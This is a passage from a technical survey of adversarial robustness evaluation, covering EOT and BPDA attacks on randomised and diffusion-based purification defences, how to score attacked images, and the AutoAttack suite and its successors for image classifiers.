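The last condition fails when the score has a jump. Suppose a detector takes a number $x$, adds noise drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, and returns a score of 1 if the result exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At $x = 0.5$, the average score is 0.5 and rises with a slope of 5. But the gradient for each draw is zero, so averaging the gradients fails for the same reason as in the rounding example.

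The first condition fails when the distribution of a defence's randomness depends on the input. For example, the purifier in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* sets the noise level separately for each image, based on the image itself. An attacker can often restore the condition by writing the noise as $\sigma(x')\,u$, with $u$ drawn from a fixed distribution, and differentiating through $\sigma$ too. Otherwise the true gradient contains another term, $\mathbb{E}_r[\ell(x', r)\, \nabla_{x'} \log p(r \mid x')]$, because changing the image changes the probabilities of the draws.

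### How many draws an attack needs

The error in the averaged gradient shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of draws. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient has a mean of 0.2 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The $\ell_\infty$ form of PGD uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, which is correct with probability $\Phi(0.2\sqrt{N})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table uses this probability to show how far a pixel has moved in the right direction, on average, after many steps, assuming the mean gradient stays the same. The pixel moves in steps of 2 and may move by up to 8.

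| Draws per step | Step in the right direction | Long-run average position, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 3.8 |
| 25 | 84% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 98% | 7.95 |

With one draw per step, the pixel moves back and forth and uses less than half of its budget on average. Once this pattern sets in, running the attack longer does not help, but taking smaller steps does, because each wrong step then moves the pixel less. If the mean of the draws were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the attacker would need four times as many draws for the same reliability.

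An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step runs the defence forwards and backwards 4,000 times for a single image. If the defence denoises in 100 steps, the forward passes alone require 400,000 evaluations of the denoising network.

### The random defences of the 2018 study

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested relied on randomness. Dhillon and colleagues switched off units at random, but kept those with large outputs more often. Xie and colleagues resized each image to a random size and then padded it with zeros at a random position. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced both defences to 0% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, the first on CIFAR-10 and the second on ImageNet.

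Xie and colleagues had already attacked their own defence with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns at once. The resulting images were fitted to those patterns and often failed on new ones. EOT draws new patterns at every step, so the image has to work across the whole distribution.

Dhillon and colleagues' defence does not strictly meet the first condition for exchanging gradient and expectation, because the probability of keeping a unit depends on its output, and therefore on the image. An average of gradients ignores that dependence, but it was still accurate enough to break the defence.

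### Averaging the loss or averaging the logits

An attacker can average the losses over the random draws, or average the logits first and compute one loss. The results differ because the loss is not a linear function of the logits. For example, if there are two classes and the true class's logit is 6 higher than the other on one draw and 4 lower on another, the cross-entropy losses are 0.002 and 4.02, which average to 2.01. Averaging the logits first gives the true class a lead of 1 and a loss of 0.31.

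The two methods also weight the draws differently. An untargeted attack that averages the losses weights each draw's gradient by the probability given to the wrong class, which is 0.2% on the first draw and 98% on the second, so nearly all the weight falls on the draw that the classifier already gets wrong. Averaging the logits weights both draws equally. A targeted attack that averages the losses uses weights of 99.8% and 2%, so it concentrates on the draw where it has not yet succeeded.

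Whether to average logits or gradients depends on how the system reaches its decision. Du and colleagues define a random purifier's prediction as the class with the largest average logit, so their attack also averages the logits. The attack in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* averages the gradients of the loss, which suits a system that uses a single random draw, as long as draws on which the system already fails add little to the gradient.

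A detector's score raises the same issue. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two equally likely draws give scores of 0.2 and 1.4. A detector that averages many draws computes a score of 0.8 and accepts the image, but a detector that uses one draw rejects it half the time. Against the second detector, an attacker could average the penalty $\max(s - \tau, 0)$ over draws, where $s$ is the score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The average penalty here is 0.2, so the attack would keep trying to lower the score on the rejected draw.

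If the classifier and the detector are both random, a tester should check both on the same random draw. An image that the classifier mislabels on 80% of draws and the detector accepts on 70% could succeed against both on 50% to 70% of draws, depending on how often the two failures coincide.

### BPDA and EOT together

Many random defences also contain a component without useful gradients, so attackers combine the two methods:

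1. Start from the clean image or a random point within the budget.
2. Make $N$ new draws of the defence's randomness.
3. For each draw, run the real classifier and detector forwards, including any rounding, denoising or decision about whether to denoise.
4. Go backwards with the same draw, using exact derivatives where they are useful and a differentiable stand-in where they are not.
5. Average the $N$ gradients, take one step and project the image back into the budget.
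6. Repeat from step 2, with new draws each time.
7. When the steps run out, fix the image and score it on draws that the attack has never used.

Steps 3 and 4 have to use the same draw so that the gradient lines up with the original image. If the defence shifted the image three pixels to the left, for example, the gradient has to be shifted three pixels to the right. The attacker can process the draws one at a time and add up their gradients, so more draws take more time but not more memory.

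*PurSAMERE* describes the combined attack as BPDA with $s$ steps and EOT with $k$ independent purification runs at each step. The paper's defence fixes the seed of its random number generator, which makes it deterministic. The white-box attacker knows the seed, so one run gives the relevant gradient and EOT is unnecessary.

### Scoring the finished image

The last step of the procedure is easy to get wrong because an attacker who checks many random draws can see an error by chance. Suppose the classifier labels an attacked image correctly on 95% of draws, and the attacker checks one draw after each of 100 steps. If the image hardly changes and the checks are independent, the chance of seeing at least one error is 99.4%. An attacker who stops at the first error and counts it as a success would then almost always report success, even though the classifier is wrong on only 5% of draws.

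*DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.88% robust accuracy for the diffusion purifier DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 70.64% under the attack used in the DiffPure paper. Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack themselves and scored the saved images on fresh random draws. Robust accuracy was 55.49% with one draw per image and 61.57% when averaged over 50 draws. DiffAttack's original evaluation used different images, which may explain part of the gap, but Du and colleagues also warn that counting an attack as successful the first time the defense fails overstates the attack's success.

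The final test can use a different number of draws from the attack. Du and colleagues compared final tests with 1, 30 and 50 draws. In three trials on the same 60 images, one draw gave robust accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%, while 50 draws gave 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%. Averaging makes the measurement steadier, but it also changes the system under test. For example, a majority vote of 51 independent draws is right about 93% of the time if the classifier is right on 60% of draws, but only about 7% of the time if it is right on 40%.

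This is why averaging moved Du and colleagues' results in opposite directions. Using 50 draws instead of 1 raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 80.39% to 86.08% under BPDA, which rarely fooled the defense, but lowered it from 43.53% to 41.76% under exact gradients.

A tester should therefore score the image as the deployed system would. If the system uses one draw, the tester should measure the share of draws on which the attack succeeds, using many single draws without averaging their logits. The tester should score clean images the same way, because a random defence also makes mistakes without any attack. In tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure labelled 89.2% of clean images correctly with one draw and 93.7% with 50. Räber and colleagues point out that this variance makes diffusion defences harder to evaluate.

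Separating the final test from the attack also saves time. For the energy-based purifier, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to score saved images, compared with 13 minutes to run the full evaluation again.

### Denoising by diffusion

DiffPure combines randomness with the memory problem described earlier. It adds fresh noise before and during its roughly 100 denoising steps, so the attacker needs many draws and must compute a gradient through all those steps for each one.

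Nie and colleagues, who designed DiffPure, computed its gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the denoising process and so avoids storing the steps. The gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim backpropagated through the purifier directly when they had enough memory. Otherwise they used a surrogate that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 draws per step on 512 CIFAR-10 images, at 8/255. DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate. The table compares their attack with BPDA on DiffPure and two related purifiers.

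| Purifier | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |

Lee and Kim also found a case where poor gradients made a useless defence look helpful. SODEF, which does not use diffusion, had 57.76% robust accuracy when the attack used the adjoint method, compared with 53.69% for the classifier without SODEF. With direct gradients, SODEF's accuracy fell to 49.28%, so it had made the classifier slightly easier to attack.

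In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) took exact gradients through the full denoising process, with the checkpointing method that Du and colleagues later used. They compared successive attacks on DiffPure, using CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim, surrogate gradients | 51.13% |
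| Exact gradients, 20 draws, 200 steps | 45.83% |
| Exact gradients, 40 draws, 200 steps | 45.64% |
| Exact gradients, 20 draws, 400 steps | 46.16% |

Doubling the draws or the steps changed the result by less than the variation between runs, which was more than one percentage point. This suggests that 20 draws were enough for this attack. The advantage of exact gradients over the surrogate is less certain, because Lee and Kim's own figure of 46.84% is only one point above the exact-gradient result, while the 51.13% in Li and colleagues' table is five points above.

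Both groups agree that the large loss of attack strength comes from BPDA and the adjoint method. Du and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, supports this because their two attacks averaged the same number of draws and differed only in their gradients. On 100 ImageNet images at 4/255, an attack with exact gradients reduced the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 defended by DiffPure to 22%, compared with 40.93% in Nie and colleagues' evaluation.

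Li and colleagues also measured how much the randomness itself protects the classifier. They replaced DiffPure's denoising method with one that adds no new noise as it denoises. Robust accuracy fell from 45.83% to 41.21%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 90.49% to 93.50%. Random denoising therefore helped modestly under a strong attack but lowered clean accuracy. By comparison, the weaker attacks had overestimated DiffPure's robustness by 25 to 35 points.

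Exact gradients still require a lot of computation. Räber and colleagues attacked a diffusion defence shortened to 9 steps, which let them differentiate through all of it, but 100 PGD iterations still took two days on two A100 GPUs. Their trained U-Net had worked well as a substitute for several image codecs, but it failed against a diffusion purifier. They suspect it could not capture how much the purifier's output varies between draws.

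Recent evaluations make different compromises. *NADD* (2026), which presents a new diffusion defence, follows Lee and Kim's protocol with 20 draws. It runs 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet. It describes the surrogate process as the most precise approximation of the gradient, although exact gradients through checkpointing had been available for more than a year. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had already combined them with EOT.

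*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents a defence for systems that distinguish genuine speech from synthetic speech. A gate decides whether to purify each recording, a design related to the image defence in *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025). The adaptive attack runs the whole pipeline, including the gate, in the forward pass, but treats the defence as the identity function in the backward pass. To limit computation, it uses 20 steps with 8 draws each, on 120 genuine and 120 synthetic recordings. In the example with a mean gradient of 0.2, 8 draws would give the right sign 71% of the time. The identity approximation is probably a more serious weakness than the small number of draws, given how badly it performed against diffusion purifiers for images, so withstanding this attack would be weak evidence of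 robustness.

### When the adaptive attack is not the strongest

Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tested a different kind of detector, which looks for defects in photographs of industrial products using only a few normal images for reference. A pretrained network turns each small patch into a vector, and the patch's score is its distance from the nearest reference patch. The attacker wants defective products to look normal and normal ones to look defective.

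Like other nearest-neighbour scores, this distance gives poor gradients, so Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict it and took gradients through the network. With four reference images, plain PGD cut the undefended detector's AUC on the MVTec-AD dataset from 97.5% to 25.8%.

The defence scores the image and seven copies randomly shifted by up to seven pixels each way, then takes the median score. Another small network moves the patch vectors back towards clean values. The adaptive attack averages gradients over ten random shifts and uses BPDA for the shift operation. The table gives results for the defended detector at 8/255 with four reference images. Detection is the AUC for whole images, and localisation measures how well the detector finds the defective region. Lower figures mean a stronger attack on both measures.

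| Dataset and measure | One-step FGSM | Plain PGD | EOT with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD, detection | 78.2% | 76.2% | **67.1%** |
| VisA, detection | 73.3% | **61.8%** | 62.5% |
| MPDD, detection | 61.6% | 59.4% | **55.4%** |
| MVTec-AD, localisation | 72.5% | **64.4%** | 64.9% |
| VisA, localisation | 81.7% | **72.1%** | 79.1% |
| MPDD, localisation | 57.3% | 59.2% | **52.1%** |

For detection, EOT with BPDA was the strongest attack on MVTec-AD and MPDD but 0.7 points weaker than plain PGD on VisA. That gap is smaller than the variation between random seeds, but the 7-point gap for localisation on VisA is larger. One possible reason is that the attack averages over shifts while the detector takes a median, so the attack may be optimising a somewhat different quantity.

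As with GeoDetect, the robustness claim should be based on the strongest attack in each row, even if it isn't the adaptive one. A tester can also find the worst case for each image by keeping the attacked version with the lowest score for each defective image and the highest score for each normal image, then recomputing the AUC. The result can't be higher than the lowest AUC from any single attack. With a random detector, the tester should choose the versions on one set of draws and compute the AUC on another, because otherwise the result will partly reflect chance.

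Khan and Krawczyk's conclusion that the adaptive attack rules out obfuscated gradients is too strong, given their localisation results. On MPDD, the one-step attack did better than 20 steps of plain PGD. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign that an iterative attack has become stuck.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Extra draws have the same limit as extra BPDA steps: they reduce random error but leave any systematic error, or bias, in place. If an estimate has bias $b$ and each draw has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared error with $N$ independent draws is

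$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

More draws shrink only the second term, and they make the attack worse if the estimate's mean has the wrong sign. Suppose the true gradient is 0.2, as before, but a poor stand-in shifts the estimate's mean to −0.1. The attack then steps in the right direction 46% of the time with 1 draw, 31% with 25 and 16% with 100.

*TARO* (2026) describes a source of bias in purifiers that run their own optimisation. Such a purifier might repeatedly apply the update

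$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\, \nabla E(x),$$

where $E$ measures how unnatural the image looks and $\eta$ is a step size. The derivative of this update is $I - \eta H$, where $I$ is the identity and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $E$. If the attacker's software treats $\nabla E(x)$ as a constant, it drops the second term and uses $I$ alone. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a second derivative of 15 along some direction, the correct factor is −0.5 but the attack uses 1, so it steps the wrong way however many draws it averages. *TARO* therefore asks evaluators both to average over the purifier's noise and to keep these second derivatives.

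A defender can also bias an attacker's gradient estimates on purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against attackers who see only a system's class probabilities and estimate gradients by comparing them. Many earlier defences added random noise to the system's responses, which an attacker can average away. This defence changes the probabilities deterministically, keeping the top class the same, so that the attacker's estimated gradient is angled away from the true one. Over 100 queries on CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the two gradients stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees.

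Javeri and colleagues tested three defences with two adaptive versions of Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. One version used EOT with 10 samples, and the other, called Pendulum, did not rely on averaging over random draws. On 1,000 ImageNet images, EOT did better against a defence that multiplies the logits by a random number, succeeding on 36.19% of images compared with 23.55% for Pendulum. Pendulum did better against the two deterministic defences. It succeeded on 30.12% of images against the new defence, compared with 24.04% for EOT, and on 40.53% against an older defence called AAA, compared with 21.94% for EOT.

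An inferred gradient 25 degrees from the true one still points mostly in the right direction, so this bias slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The defence also does nothing against a white-box attacker, who can take gradients from the underlying classifier and ignore the altered probabilities.

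## AutoAttack and its four component attacks

Every attack described so far requires its user to choose a step size, a loss and a number of steps, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run on a new classifier without tuning. They traced many failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, so they wrote a version that sets its own step size, gave it a new loss, and combined it with two existing attacks. The suite, AutoAttack, is now the usual test of a classifier's robustness. It uses only the classifier's logits, so as published it ignores whether a detector would accept the image.

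### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at several fixed step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not give better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to a PGD attack's strength.

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress slows. The user sets only the number of iterations, $N$. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, with step size $\eta$, each iteration computes

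$$z_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big),$$

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big).$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way to that point and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum matters most at the start, when the step size is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range. Suppose a pixel may move by 8 in either direction and the first step takes it to +8. If the gradient then changes sign, an ordinary step of 16 would send the pixel to −8. With momentum, it moves to $8 - 12 + 2 = -2$.

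APGD reviews its progress at checkpoints, which fall at fractions $p_j$ of the $N$ iterations:

$$p_0 = 0,\qquad p_1 = 0.22,\qquad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06).$$

For 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
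2. The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, 16 successful steps out of 22 trigger a halving, but 17 do not. The second condition detects cycles. A loss that repeatedly runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and drops back to 0 rises on three steps out of four, which is enough to avoid a halving under the first condition, even though its best value never improves.

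The long first interval gives APGD time to explore the whole set of allowed perturbations. After halving the step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and searches more finely around it. When Croce and Hein allowed more iterations, the loss rose more slowly but ended higher.

### How a confident classifier loses its gradient

A better step size doesn't help if the gradient is zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits,

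$$\nabla_x L(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where the weights depend on the predicted probabilities. Suppose the logits are 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The probabilities are about 0.718, 0.264, 0.013 and 0.005, so the first two logits get weights of −0.282 and 0.264, and PGD has a useful direction.

Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the label of any image, but it increases the true class's lead from 1 to 1,000. The second class's probability is then about $e^{-1000}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The true class's probability rounds to 1, so every weight in the sum is zero. The $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it could still use a tiny gradient, but a gradient of exactly zero gives it no direction to move in.

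Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much stronger.

Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the softmax and uses the logits directly:

$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y .$$

This is the margin with its sign reversed, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. But its size depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

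### The difference of logits ratio

Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the predicted label. Croce and Hein wanted a loss with the same property. Subtracting one logit from another removes any added constant, and dividing the result by another such difference cancels the scale.

The gap between the top two logits would be a bad divisor. For a correctly classified image, the numerator is that same gap, so the ratio would always be 1 and its gradient would be zero. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss therefore divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

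$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ lists the classes from the largest logit to the smallest. For logits of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the loss is

$$-\frac{5-4}{5-1} = -0.25 .$$

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 gives $-1000/4000$, so the loss is still −0.25, and the gradient with respect to the image is also unchanged. The loss stays between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive when it is wrong. If the third logit rises from 1 to 3, the loss falls to −0.5, so the attack favours images where one wrong class has a logit close to the true class's and the other logits stay well below.

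A targeted version puts the target class $t$ in the numerator. With the same divisor, it would be stuck at −1 whenever the target had the third-largest logit, so Croce and Hein changed the divisor to use the average of the third- and fourth-largest:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

In the example, the loss is −0.22 for the second class, −0.89 for the third and −1.11 for the fourth. The targeted formula needs at least four classes, and the untargeted one needs at least three.

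### Which change helps more

To separate the effects of the two changes, Croce and Hein ran PGD and APGD with each loss on 43 classifiers trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They tried PGD with and without momentum and with three step sizes. The table gives average robust accuracy for APGD and for the PGD setting that most often did best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

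| Attack | Cross-entropy | C&W loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing PGD with APGD lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 4.4 points for PGD and 5.5 for APGD, so the loss mattered more than the step size. The table understates APGD's practical advantage, though, because Croce and Hein picked that PGD setting after seeing the results of all six. The best setting varied by classifier, and a tester who tried only one could have done much worse.

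On average, DLR was only slightly better than the C&W loss, but it was more dependable. On individual models, the C&W loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For classifiers trained for $\ell_2$ robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where PGD worked best with a fixed step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein took this as a sign of masked gradients, since PGD with such a large step behaves more like a random search with some guidance. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which uses random search.

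### FAB and Square Attack

APGD searches for any adversarial image within a fixed budget. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) instead searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget.

Let $g(x) = z_y - z_t$ be the true class's lead over class $t$. FAB treats $g$ as a linear function near the current image, which gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary:

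$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_*}.$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the norm in the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the lead is 3 and that sum is 150, changing every pixel value by 0.02, or about 5/255, should make the two classes' scores equal.

FAB steps to the estimated boundary and pulls the result towards the original image. If the classifier mislabels the new image, FAB moves part of the way back to the original and tries again, saving the mislabelled image if its change is the smallest so far. Each estimate is slightly wrong because the real boundary is curved, and the repeated steps correct the error.

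The original version of FAB compares the boundaries with every other class at each iteration, so it needs a gradient for every class. This is practical for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but takes too much computation for the thousand classes of ImageNet. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers one other class at a time.

Square Attack uses only the model's class scores, not its gradients. It repeatedly changes the colours inside a randomly placed square and keeps each change that improves the loss. The squares start large, covering about 80% of the image, and shrink on a fixed schedule. A defence that makes the model's gradients zero or wrong does not affect this search. When good gradients exist, the search is less efficient than gradient-based attacks, and on most of the CIFAR-10 models it was the weakest of the four attacks.

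### How an image passes through the suite

The standard version runs the attacks in a fixed order:

| Order | Attack | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD on cross-entropy, untargeted | One run of 100 iterations |
| 2 | APGD on the targeted DLR loss | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| 4 | Square Attack | 5,000 queries |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. An image that the classifier mislabels without any attack counts as a failure. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks, and robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it labels correctly after all four.

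Combining attacks helps even when they are about equally strong, because they succeed on different images. On Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack left 44.28% of images correctly classified, and the full suite left 44.04%.

The first release of AutoAttack used untargeted versions of DLR and FAB. Croce and Hein switched to targeted versions in August 2020, which made the suite more accurate and faster on datasets with many classes. AutoAttack+, which takes more computation, runs both kinds and gives the untargeted gradient attacks five restarts. Since March 2021, the code has also supported $\ell_1$ budgets, which limit the sum of the changes to all pixel values.

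### Random classifiers and the code's warnings

Croce and Hein modified the suite for randomized classifiers. APGD uses the untargeted losses and averages 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT. They left out FAB because it looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and random variation easily undoes such changes. Square Attack accepts a change only if it improves the average loss over 20 passes, and they cut it to 1,000 iterations to save time.

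Cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR on these classifiers. Croce and Hein point out that maximising cross-entropy lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class, so the classifier is more likely to still give a wrong label on the next random draw.

According to the documentation for the released code (Croce and Hein, 2020, *AutoAttack*), the version for random classifiers runs only the two forms of APGD, so it has no attack that works without gradients. A classifier that is random and also masks its gradients could therefore pass. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes such classifiers. Its networks were fully differentiable but still masked their gradients remarkably well. Black-box attacks such as Square Attack partly worked on these networks, but failed once the networks were combined into a simple random ensemble.

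Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the code, that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single evaluation. When the standard version runs on a randomized classifier, one chance misclassification therefore counts as a success, and the suite stops attacking that image.

In September 2021, Croce and Hein added checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable. Before the attacks start, the code checks whether repeated runs on the same images give different outputs, whether the outputs look like probabilities instead of logits, whether the model seems to run an optimisation on each input, and whether there are enough classes for the targeted attacks. After the attacks finish, it checks whether Square Attack succeeded on images where the gradient attacks had failed, which suggests that the gradients were masked. These checks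 only print warnings, so a tester who reads just the final accuracy can miss them.

### The original evaluation

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, using the same settings for all of them. Of the 49 deterministic classifiers, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their designers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The designers of the remaining classifier had already attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of theirs.

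The table shows why the suite needs different kinds of attack. It covers five CIFAR-10 defences at nearly equal budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. The first row is Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, and the last is Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all activation, described earlier.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
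| Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

APGD with the targeted DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the other three attacks failed badly on some model. This version of APGD was furthest behind on Xiao and colleagues' network, where Square Attack did best and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack was also the strongest on MNIST.

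AutoAttack also lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests of randomized classifiers, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them. The accuracy of a defence by Yang and colleagues that combined randomness with adversarial training fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

It is usually impossible to know how close AutoAttack comes to the true robust accuracy, but one MNIST network allows a check. Its designers proved that at least 93.32% of its test images were safe within the budget. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%, so the vulnerable images it missed make up at most 0.64% of the test set.

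AutoAttack fell much further short on Xiao and colleagues' network. When Croce and Hein doubled Square Attack's queries and gave it ten restarts, it reduced accuracy on a sample of 500 images to 8.0%, less than half the accuracy under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, written for this activation, left almost no accuracy even on an adversarially trained network. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It can show that a defence is weaker than claimed, but defences that pass still need to be tested with attacks designed for them.

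### AutoAttack and its successors in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation in October 2020. The leaderboard excludes classifiers with zero gradients, randomised classifiers, and classifiers that run an optimisation on each input, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Its rankings therefore mostly cover models that AutoAttack is suited to evaluating.

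Designers soon began running AutoAttack themselves. In Croce and Hein's last list of CIFAR-10 results, many reported accuracies are within 0.1 percentage points of those measured with AutoAttack, although one defence with a reported accuracy of 71.22% fell to 1.35% under AutoAttack. Designers may also be tempted to build defences that beat a shared test and little else. RobustBench therefore welcomes adaptive attacks and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model.

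*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers regard AutoAttack as the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's current standard tool. But recent work questions whether it needs all four attacks.

In *Less is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each attack adds, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the share of images broken after each stage at 8/255 and the average number of queries per image, counting forward and backward passes. It compares an adversarially trained Wide ResNet with a network that relies on obfuscated gradients.

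| Attacks run so far | Wide ResNet: broken | Queries | Obfuscated gradients: broken | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 65.6% | 142 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 76.7% | 610 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 76.7% | 1,210 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.3% | 1,766 |

On the Wide ResNet, FAB and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the queries and broke no further images. The result was almost the same on two other adversarially trained networks. Melis and colleagues conclude that the full suite is not worth the extra queries for models of this kind. On the network with obfuscated gradients, however, Square Attack added almost 10 points. A tester rarely knows in advance that a new defence has sound gradients, so Square Attack is worth keeping as a check. The case for FAB is weaker, but it broke no further images partly because it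 runs after both forms of APGD and only receives the images they failed to break.

Some researchers run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and tests a quarter of the CIFAR images. The paper argues that vulnerable images usually fail within a few steps. This is plausible, and APGD adjusts the spacing of its checkpoints for shorter runs. But apart from random variation, a reduced test can only match or overstate the accuracy that the full suite would find on the same images. The paper's results are not directly comparable with RobustBench's.

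Other researchers have tried to make the search more efficient. Adaptive Auto Attack, by Ye Liu and colleagues, abandons images it identifies as hard to attack, leaving more iterations for the rest. It found lower robust accuracy than existing methods on every one of nearly 50 defences, using about a tenth of the iterations on average. The method adapts to a classifier's images during a run, unlike an adaptive attack that someone designs around a particular defence.

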